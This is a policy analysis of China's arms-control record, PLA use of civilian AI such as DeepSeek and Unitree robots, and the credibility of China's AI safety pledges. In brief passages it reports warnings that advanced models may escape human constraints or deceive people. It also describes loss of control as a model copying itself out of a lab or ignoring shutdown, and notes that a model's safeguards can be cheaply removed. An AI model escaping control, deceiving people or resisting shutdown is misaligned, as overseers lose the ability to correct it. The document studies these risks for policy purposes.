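China and Russia had been promoting a ban on weapons in space since 2002, and in February 2008 they presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva. Parties would promise not to place weapons in orbit and not to use or threaten force against space objects. The draft would still let them build, store and test ground-based missiles like the one China had just fired, and it left verification for later. Russia and China revised the draft in 2014 but still did not ban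 building, storing or testing these missiles.

The 2007 test did not contradict the terms of the proposal, since China destroyed its own satellite from the ground. But the draft would have banned orbital weapons, including the space-based missile interceptors that China feared the United States might build, while allowing the anti-satellite weapon that China already had. This is the clearest precedent for the hedging view of China's policy on autonomous weapons.

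The United States had also destroyed satellites, one in a 1985 test and a failing one of its own in February 2008, at a much lower altitude where the debris soon burned up. It rejected the draft treaty without offering a better one at the time. But in April 2022 it promised to stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and that December 155 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling on all states to do the same. China and Russia were among the nine that voted against it. China argued that the resolution ignored the larger problem of weapons in space and favoured countries that had already finished their tests. The objection has some merit, though China had also completed a successful test in 2007.

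### When China accepts a limit that hurts

Alastair Iain Johnston, the Harvard political scientist whose research Kania cited, has tried to explain why China sometimes accepts arms control that constrains it. In his book *Social States* (2008), he looked for commitments that neither threats nor rewards could account for. His most important example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996. By the Arms Control Association's count, China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so stopping left Chinese weapons designers with far less data than their American counterparts. Chinese negotiators demanded an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and dropped the demand only near the end of the talks.

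Johnston concluded that China signed largely because it cared about its standing. Most of the world wanted the treaty and the other nuclear powers were ready to accept it, so China would have been conspicuous if it had refused. He found that China had similar motives for accepting the CCW's revised landmines protocol, which requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable. China did not join the complete ban on anti-personnel mines that other states agreed to in 1997, and neither did the United States or Russia.

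China's compliance with the test ban is now in dispute. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of having conducted nuclear explosive tests and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its treaty obligations. China replied that it had never violated the treaty. An on-site inspection might settle the question, but the treaty provides for one only after it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. If the accusation is correct, China secretly broke the promise that is the best evidence of its restraint.

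Johnston's explanation fits several of the other cases. China agreed to negotiate on lasers soon after the United States dropped its opposition, and it ratified the chemical weapons treaty on the same day as the United States. The explanation does not fit the 2022 vote on anti-satellite tests, when China rejected a limit that the United States had already accepted and 155 states supported. Russia's opposition may have made it easier for China to refuse, since China was again not the only major power to do so.

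On this account, China is under little pressure to accept a broad rule on autonomous weapons as long as the United States and Russia also oppose one. If both dropped their opposition, China's concern for its reputation would start to matter. The US change of policy on blinding lasers had an effect within weeks, but those weapons mattered much less to the PLA than autonomy does.

### Why autonomy is a different case

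China's record on other weapons is only a rough guide to how it would treat an agreement on autonomous weapons, because these are harder to inspect and easier to change. Changing a drone's software leaves no physical trace like those that reveal other weapons programmes. A chemical weapons plant needs equipment and raw materials and leaves residues that a laboratory can detect, and an anti-satellite test scatters debris that foreign radars can track.

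The PLA could also make such a change very late. An army that has stopped producing chemical shells needs time to start again, but China could comply with a ban on autonomous weapons for twenty years, with every drone requiring an operator's approval, and then install different software in the first week of a war. Its past compliance would give other governments little warning. Among the earlier cases, lasers pose the most similar problem, because the same beam may dazzle at one distance and blind at another, and the laser protocol has no inspections.

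China objects to a broad ban on autonomous weapons partly because the technology also has civilian uses. The chemical weapons treaty weakens that argument. Many of the chemicals that can go into weapons are also used in products such as pesticides, plastics and medicines, so the treaty bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose and lets inspectors into industrial plants. China accepted both terms, along with a ban on developing chemical weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise allow self-driving lorries and forbid munitions that nobody can recall, though it would still be hard to verify.

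## How civilian AI reaches the Chinese military

The PLA gets much of its AI from companies and universities that also work for civilian customers. How closely these developers are tied to the PLA affects how much other countries can infer from China's conduct on weapons about its promises on civilian AI. If the PLA directs the developers' work, a developer's promise means little without the PLA's agreement. If the PLA only buys or downloads products made for everyone, developers could keep promises about their own conduct but could not guarantee how the PLA uses those products.

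### Policy, law and money

Chinese leaders have tried to link the civilian and defence industries since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, mainly to help the civilian economy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), traces military-civil fusion to Hu Jintao, who introduced it in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the PLA is also supposed to draw on civilian technology, and private firms to compete with inefficient state arms makers. Officials now use the term less in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in their goals.

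The Party sets the direction, and the government encourages companies to follow it. Since 2013 the government has reformed military procurement to let more private firms take part. Civilian technology firms can get subsidies and tax incentives for adapting their products to military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

A typical purchase starts when a PLA unit or a state arms maker publishes a request. Companies bid, and the buyer announces the winner, usually with the price. A small contract can be worth winning because it may lead to invitation-only PLA contracts, which are often more profitable than civilian sales. Requests often set short deadlines, so the PLA can try out many products cheaply.

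The law also gives the state ways to compel companies. Companies must hand over data when the government asks, as NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* notes. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency. Neither law obliges an AI company to design weapons in peacetime, but a company that turned down the PLA could not count on an independent court to protect it.

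### Universities that work for the PLA

The universities closest to the PLA are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", among them Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. These public universities are under the industry ministry and combine ordinary teaching with weapons research. McFaul and colleagues found that the seven won 114 AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024. Harbin Engineering University, for example, won one for software to reorganise the tasks of a swarm of underwater drones. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, won another 92.

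Universities with a mainly civilian reputation also won contracts. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15. According to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, that university's projects included tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones quickly and working on a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons.

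Foreign partners cannot easily tell which universities do such work. McFaul and colleagues checked the 51 universities that had won at least two contracts against risk ratings from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The institute had rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had not rated the other eight. East China Normal University, which it rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings.

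### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues based these counts on 2,857 award notices for AI-related military contracts, published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords, had an OpenAI language model check each notice, and settled disagreements between the two methods by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, so the sample includes simulators and logistics systems as well as drones and target recognition.

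In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more and divided them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. The table covers these 338. Its number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is an estimate from the study's averages.

| Group | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
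|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The nontraditional vendors won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. But state firms and defence-linked institutes made up 11 of the 15 vendors with the most contracts. CETC, which makes the Atlas swarm, won 90, the most of any state firm.

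Most vendors supplied software or parts. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a whole weapon system.

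However, some vendors in the study are not purely private. Tengden's founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies reported about themselves, and they expect many to have informal or hidden ties to the state. The sample also leaves out classified contracts. State firms probably win most of those, in which case these figures overstate the vendors' share of the PLA's AI work.

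### How the PLA can use an open model

The PLA can also use civilian AI without buying anything from its developer. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and train it further on their own data. A PLA unit can do this without the developer's knowledge, on a network with no internet connection or through a contractor.

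American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States and has never paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one, according to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

Civilian AI matters to the Chinese military because commercial laboratories, rather than the government, appear to build China's most capable models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA will benefit from the laboratories' progress whether or not it has contracts with them. A developer's safeguards may be removed when a model passes to the military. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of removing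 them from one leading open model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

### The PLA and DeepSeek

The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025 for nearly matching American ones at a much lower claimed cost. Within months, PLA units were asking for them by name. A Reuters investigation printed in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and only one that referred to Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents involving DeepSeek over six months. These are a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices the procurement platform posts each day, though most of those notices have nothing to do with AI.

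The requested uses range from office work to combat. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, in which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick also describe a request for a model for "psychological attack" and propaganda.

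By 2026 the PLA was asking for a wider choice of models. Prokerala reports that in May the PLA invited comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network, where they would help develop software and AI agents. In a July notice, it sought DeepSeek or Qwen to write medical records and assist doctors. The PLA seems to treat these models as interchangeable, which makes it less dependent on any one developer.

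Some patents and products link DeepSeek more closely to weapons. Reuters found a patent application from Beihang University for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions drone swarms make when targeting other drones and light aircraft. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a combat-support vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour and reportedly runs on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this claim or establish whether all the products existed, and a patent application does not mean that anyone has built the invention.

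Chinese military researchers have doubts about the models. Cheung and Lau cite work linked to the PLA's artillery and air defence academy, in which specialists judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones in the field. The smaller V3 would fit better, but it reasoned less well and sometimes recommended dangerous tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others, like the experts in Bresnick's study, worried that nobody could follow how a model reached its decisions. These assessments cover 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

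### What DeepSeek has to do with it

This is good evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, but not that the company is helping it get them. The contracts that Cheung and Lau describe went to other companies, mostly private ones. One of the largest winners was Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker cleared for classified work that builds its systems around Huawei chips. A contractor can install DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek's involvement.

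In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations that went beyond open access to its models. The official said the company had supplied technology services to PLA research institutions and was named more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. A department spokesperson repeated the main accusation on the record that October. The department did not publish its evidence, and Reuters could not verify the procurement figures. Even if they are right, the mentions could all come from buyers and contractors who downloaded DeepSeek's models without the company's help.

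DeepSeek and China's Defence Ministry did not reply when Reuters asked about the military use of DeepSeek's technology. The Foreign Ministry objected in general terms, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

The US government has not acted consistently on its accusation. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).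 Because trade diplomacy affects these decisions, they are a poor guide to the strength of the secret evidence.

Another developer, Zhipu, faces a more specific accusation. In November 2026 two House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. Prokerala notes that they did not say what the visitors discussed. A meeting would be better evidence of cooperation than a tender, because it involves the developer itself, but the visitors could have been customers, partners or inspectors. The committees also did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

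Military use of a company's AI model is weak evidence that the company consented. Chinese military researchers have reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*), but this does not show that either American company wanted to help the PLA.

### Robot dogs and drones

Chinese state media have published images of military drills with armed robot dogs made by Unitree, which sells robots worldwide. In 2022, Unitree had publicly promised, along with Boston Dynamics and other manufacturers, not to put weapons on its general-purpose robots. It did not answer questions from Reuters about its work for the PLA. Unitree may have broken its promise, or the PLA may have bought ordinary robots from a dealer and fitted the guns itself.

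The PLA has also asked for Unitree's robots by name. McFaul and Bresnick found procurement documents requesting them, along with drones from DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones. DJI has long said that it does not make or sell drones for military use. That may well be true of its own sales, but soldiers can buy its drones in shops, and both sides in the Ukraine war have turned them into weapons. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them.

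Several US congressional committee chairmen do not accept that such companies supply the military only inadvertently. In December 2025 they asked the Pentagon to list both Unitree and DeepSeek as Chinese military companies, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025). Other governments need to know whether a company tries to stop military use once it learns of it, for example by cutting off dealers or refusing repairs. The images and tenders are not enough to establish this.

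### How well fusion works

The contract data suggest that military-civil fusion brings civilian technology into the military on a limited scale. The prices stated in 2,090 notices totalled $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. Secret contracts would raise the total, perhaps by a lot. But a typical contract with a nontraditional vendor is worth about $170,000, which pays for a small project or a trial rather than a new weapon for the whole army.

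Private companies also face old barriers. State firms have long received most major weapons contracts without competition, which makes Tengden's drone unusual. McFaul and colleagues judge that Beijing's reforms have had mixed success and that state firms remain protected, especially in large weapons programmes. In the public notices, the vendors won 61% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, close to the state firms' 63%. However, each notice names at most three bidders, so many failed bids are missing.

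It is also unclear how much of the private sector's role is due to military-civil fusion. Chinese technology companies grew enormously over the same two decades, and the PLA would probably have bought from them anyway. DeepSeek's models spread through Chinese companies and government offices in 2025 just as they did through the PLA. On this view, fusion partly describes what would happen without a policy once civilian technology became better than what arms makers can produce. That makes the policy less sinister but the transfer of technology harder to stop, since the PLA would keep gaining from civilian AI even if Beijing abandoned fusion.

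Other armed forces also buy AI from civilian companies, often on a larger scale. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts to xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with a potential value of at least $200 million, as GovExec (2025) reported. That is about twice the disclosed value of the contracts that the 243 Chinese vendors won in two years. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* puts the potential value of the department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion in 2026, or 98.9% of the federal total. The comparison is rough because the US figures are upper limits that the department may never spend, and the Chinese figures leave out secret work.

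A greater difference is how freely a company can refuse. Anthropic was able to publicly refuse the US government some military uses of its model, although Washington then blacklisted it. No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused the PLA, and doing so would be risky because the Party controls the courts and the press. DeepSeek's silence is therefore hard to interpret, since a company would have reason to keep quiet whether it was helping the PLA willingly or wished it could refuse.

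## What the record implies for China's civilian AI safety pledges

Since 2023 China has made promises about civilian AI, mostly about keeping powerful models safe and under human control. Other governments can rarely check whether China keeps these promises, so they have to judge partly by its conduct elsewhere, including its proposal on autonomous weapons. That proposal is useful evidence only to the extent that the civilian promises resemble it.

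### The pledges and their military exemptions

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) sets out principles for all countries. The ministry wanted developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also supported risk-based testing and an international AI institution within the UN framework. In the initiative's one sentence on military AI, the ministry urged all countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to researching, developing and applying the technology. The initiative therefore covers development, which China had left out of the ban it proposed in 2018, but it would be hard to show that a government had failed to be prudent.

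Two weeks later, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing a declaration at a British summit on AI safety. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) focuses on the most capable general-purpose models and on two dangers, deliberate misuse and loss of control. The signatories resolved to study the risks together and to develop policies that could differ with "national circumstances". The declaration does not mention military AI, even to exclude it.

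The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points, most of them about spreading AI, for example by building data centres and helping developing countries. The tenth, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing models and shared information about threats, but much of it is a promise to "explore" or "promote" such measures. The plan does not repeat China's 2023 request for prudence in military AI, although China addressed the subject in other papers in 2025.

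Chinese companies have made commitments of their own. In May 2024, Zhipu joined 15 other developers in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on testing, data security and transparency. Both sets of commitments concern the safety of the models and do not restrict sales to armed forces. Unitree did promise not to arm its robots, but that was part of a separate pledge by robot makers.

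AI guardrails were on the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but TNW reported that no signed text followed. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The separate memorandum suggests that the AI channel is mainly for civilian incidents, but the published terms do not exclude military ones.

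The latest understanding is about military AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

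The first of these rules might require a person to take part in every decision to strike, while the last would let a commander order an operation and release a swarm that then chose its own targets. This is an American account of what the leaders agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

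### Why distrust might carry over

The argument for distrusting China's civilian pledges starts from the fact that the same state also makes its pledges on autonomous weapons. The Foreign Ministry issued the 2023 initiative and also prepares China's papers for the Geneva talks, and the Party has authority over the ministry, the companies and the PLA. Chinese officials sometimes treat civilian AI safety and autonomous weapons as one subject. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador. Zhang asked countries to prevent risks beyond human control and, in the same sentence, to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". If China presents the two as a single policy, others can reasonably consider its record on weapons when judging its civilian pledges.

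The next premise is that China words its promises to exempt what it wants to keep. This is well supported for weapons, since the proposed ban covers none of the PLA systems that outsiders can describe. It is less accurate for civilian AI, because the initiative and the action plan impose so few obligations that exemptions are hardly necessary. But like the weapons proposal, they leave "human control" undefined and let each country decide how to achieve it.

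As in Geneva, China can also recommend limits on AI without having to accept any, as long as Washington refuses them. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. Xi may have been sincere, but the exchange did not test whether he was.

The last premise is that civilian models reach the military. A developer may therefore keep every promise about its own service and still supply the model on which a military system is built. China's civilian policy makes this easier, because both the initiative and the action plan promote open-source AI. Open models also have defensive uses. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote them partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them.

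These premises give other countries good reason to read each of China's civilian pledges literally and to assume that it permits whatever it does not forbid. They also show that a civilian pledge might do little to limit the PLA, even if China kept it perfectly. But they do not show that China would break a pledge. A government may carefully exempt its weapons from a promise because it expects to keep that promise. The premises therefore do not support the critics' conclusion that other countries should discount the civilian pledges as heavily as China's proposed weapons ban.

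### Reasons to judge the civilian pledges separately

Different institutions would have to carry out the civilian pledges. China's diplomats cannot bind the PLA, but the ministries that regulate civilian AI have power over the companies that develop it. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans China's economy, and other departments issued an action plan on international AI cooperation, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). If one of these ministries agreed to a testing standard with foreign governments, it could order Chinese developers to meet it.

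This argument fails where civilian and military work overlap. A regulator can order DeepSeek to test a model but cannot make the PLA test its own version. The separation between institutions is therefore a reason to trust promises about what companies sell to the public, but not promises about everything China builds with AI.

China also has its own reasons to prevent a loss of control over AI. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the problems of governing AI internationally. Qing writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Eleven days later Qiushi's website republished the warning in a shorter extract, so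 its editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

The warning resembles Xi's language. MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, records that Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Straits Times reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic had warned about. MIRI also cites the computer scientist Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, who predicted that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. MIRI chose these statements because they are encouraging. They show that prominent people in China hold such views, but not how many officials disagree.

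A promise is easier to believe if breaking it would hurt the government that made it. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful model, China would probably be among the first to suffer, and the Party is especially wary of anything it cannot control. The Party therefore has a reason to keep Chinese models controllable even if no foreigner inspects them. This gives little reason to trust pledges about harm that would fall mainly on others. A model that reliably obeys its operators is safe from the Party's point of view, even if they can use it to attack another country's power grid.

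A government that fears losing control of AI may still hurry to build it because it thinks a rival will otherwise get there first. Chinese leaders know this. In a speech at Davos in January 2025, quoted by MIRI, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". The PLA argues for autonomous weapons on the grounds that an opponent will not wait, and the same argument could be made for skipping safety tests on a civilian model.

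Qing's essay is not a commitment, and parts of it serve other Chinese aims. Qing blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and opposes imposing one model of regulation on everyone. Qing says distrust between the major powers has made it hard to cooperate on controlling military AI, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may build trust, but it also postpones the subjects on which an agreement would restrict China most.

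Qing's Qiushi essay discusses weapons more frankly than China's diplomats tend to. Qing writes that countries are deploying autonomous platforms faster, that AI command systems leave less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing also argues that existing law is ill suited to restraining autonomous weapons and leaves gaps in responsibility for war crimes. These concerns apply to weapons that can tell targets apart, which China's proposed ban would not cover. Qing describes advanced civilian AI agents as already evolving in ways that ordinary tests cannot predict. China's definition of an unacceptable weapon includes a similar trait, evolution, so at least one writer in the Party's leading journal seems to think this trait is no longer hypothetical.

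The essay is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than a speech in Geneva because it appeared in Chinese in a journal that Party officials read, so it was not aimed only at improving China's image abroad. However, Qing asks for "long-term dialogue" on autonomous weapons and does not propose a rule for the PLA.

Domestic law is the other reason to treat the civilian pledges differently. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow the government's requirements on training data and content. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Hundreds of services have registered, and regulators can suspend services that break the rules. No comparable public rule requires the PLA to keep its weapons under human control.

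But these rules do not enforce everything China has promised abroad. They were written largely to control what chatbots tell people, and a company can pass a test for politically acceptable answers without showing that its model would obey a shutdown command. They also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model for its own use, or for the PLA, without being subject to the rules. China's Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission.

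### How much a gap should change a judgement

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much China's narrow wording should affect trust. Suppose a state is either unreliable, meaning it breaks promises when keeping them is against its interests, or literal, meaning it keeps the exact terms of its promises and nothing more. An observer who knows nothing else gives each possibility a 50% chance. The observer then notices that the state's promise restricts less than it seems to.

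In a hypothetical group of 100 unreliable states and 100 literal ones, if an unreliable state shows such a gap with probability 0.9 and a literal one with probability 0.8, then 90 unreliable states and 80 literal ones would show it. About 53% of these 170 states are unreliable. Seeing the gap therefore raises an observer's suspicion by only three percentage points, from 50%, because literal states produce gaps nearly as often as unreliable ones.

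The starting point matters far more than the evidence. Someone who began with a 20% suspicion of China would end at 22%, and someone who began at 80% would end at 82%. They would disagree about as much as before, even though both had weighed the same evidence correctly.

China has shown many gaps of this kind, but they are far from independent. The 2018 and 2022 papers repeat the same definition, and a ministry that habitually drafts cautiously will do so in every document. Ten independent gaps would raise a 50% suspicion to about 76%, but ten overlapping ones should raise it by less.

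The result depends heavily on how common such gaps are among states that keep their word. If only 50 of the 100 literal states showed one, suspicion would rise to 64%, and if only 20 did, to 82%. It therefore matters whether other military powers also make promises that do not restrict their own programmes.

States often leave military AI out of general AI agreements and laws. The United States, Britain, France, India and Israel all joined the Bletchley Declaration, which does not mention military AI. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States drafted and states adopted without a vote in March 2024, applied only to non-military AI. China's silence about its armed forces in civilian AI documents is therefore normal, and is almost no help in judging whether China is trustworthy.

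China's weapons proposal is a more unusual kind of gap than leaving armed forces out of a text about civilian technology, because it calls for a ban on a class of weapons but defines the class so that the ban spares China's own. Many powers avoid this gap by not proposing a ban, which makes them more candid but not more restrained. To estimate how common the gap is, researchers would have to collect the bans that major powers have proposed over several decades and check how many would have affected the proposer's own forces. Without such a study, the figure of 0.8 is a guess, and someone who thinks that honest states seldom propose such bans has reason to be more suspicious than the example suggests.

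Some evidence would raise the observer's suspicion much more. Suppose investigators proved that China had secretly broken an important binding agreement, and that 30 of the 100 unreliable states but only 2 of the 100 literal ones would be caught doing so. Suspicion would rise from 50% to 94%. An accusation by a rival is weaker evidence, because rivals also accuse innocent states. If 30 unreliable states and 15 literal ones faced such an accusation, suspicion would rise to 67%. The American charge that China secretly tested nuclear weapons is still only an accusation, so whether it is true matters more for judging China's promises than anything in its Geneva papers.

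Evidence can also lower suspicion. Suppose that, of equal numbers of literal and unreliable states, 40 literal ones but only 10 unreliable ones would accept an inspected limit on something their armed forces wanted. Seeing a state accept such a limit would then reduce a 50% suspicion that it is unreliable to 20%. China's acceptance of chemical weapons inspections is weaker evidence of this kind, because it probably did not want the weapons much. A comparable step for civilian AI would be to let foreign experts test an unreleased Chinese model and publish their findings.

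The calculation estimates whether a state will keep its promises, but not whether those promises are worth having. Even if an observer became certain that China was a literal state, the request for a "prudent and responsible attitude" would not prevent the PLA from building anything.

### Questions to ask of any pledge

China's reliability is hard to estimate from its wording, so other governments can learn more by examining each pledge, using China's record as a guide to what to look for.

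The five traits that define the weapons covered by China's proposed ban make it narrower than it sounds. A civilian pledge on "loss of control" could have the same problem, because the term could mean that a model copies itself out of a laboratory, that it ignores a shutdown command, or merely that it gives answers the government dislikes. The definition should let an outsider decide whether a particular system or event falls under it. It should also be hard to evade with a small change, such as adding a stop command that no one expects to use.

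**Does the pledge cover development or only use?** This matters even more for civilian AI than for weapons, because some of the dangers arise before anyone releases a model. The model might escape during training or testing, or someone might steal its weights. A pledge about "deployment" or "services to the public" would cover neither case.

**Does the pledge exempt the military?** An explicit exemption at least openly limits the pledge. A pledge that doesn't mention the military can be harder to interpret, since each side may assume what suits it. Because the PLA can use civilian models, the pledge should also state whether it still applies to a model that a military user has modified.

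A government reveals little by promising to avoid something it never wanted to do. A pledge reveals more if it requires a sacrifice, which may be cancelling a project, delaying a release, or giving information to a competitor. The government must also expect to make that sacrifice, rather than count on another country to veto the agreement that would require it.

Inspectors who can go where they choose provide the strongest check on a pledge. Short of that, a foreign laboratory might test a model, or a government might compare what it was told with what it can observe for itself. If only the state that made the pledge can judge compliance, the pledge is a statement of intent, however carefully the state defined its terms.

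A pledge can be strong on one of these questions and weak on the others. The laser protocol has a carefully written definition but no inspections, and the Xi–Biden statement on nuclear weapons was made by both heads of state but cannot be verified.

### Two pledges put to the test

The 2023 initiative is China's best-known statement on civilian AI. The incident channel of September 2026 is much more limited, but it requires two governments to act together.

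| Question | Global AI Governance Initiative | US–China incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Human control" undefined | "AI-related incidents" undefined in public |
| Development or use | Both | Could cover incidents in either |
| Military AI | One sentence urging prudence | Unclear; separate military memorandum |
| Cost | Almost none | Potentially high when an incident occurs |
| Who can check | No one | The other government, in part |

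The initiative is broader than China's proposed weapons ban because it calls for AI to always remain under human control, while the ban would apply only to systems with a specific list of traits. A critic could cite the initiative against the PLA, for example by asking how a swarm that keeps fighting after losing its radio link remains under human control.

China could easily reply that a commander had chosen the area and launched the swarm, because it never stated what human control requires. The initiative also commits China to almost nothing. In it, China promised to support discussions of an international institution, but not to join one or admit its inspectors. The ministry wanted AI systems that others could "review", but did not say who would review them. The day after the Bletchley Declaration was agreed, a smaller group of governments and companies discussed safety testing, and *Safety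 Testing* (UK Government, 2023) does not list China among them. China's absence is weak evidence of reluctance, since Britain chose whom to invite, but it left China outside an early effort to have governments test models.

The initiative is therefore useful mainly as a standard to quote back at China. Other governments should not reduce their own precautions because of it, whether or not they think China is sincere.

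The incident channel looks no better on paper. The two sides did not publish a definition of an incident, and they use different names for the technology. The White House calls the accompanying talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When asked about the name, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American term. As with the Xi–Biden nuclear statement, China did not insist on agreeing definitions first.

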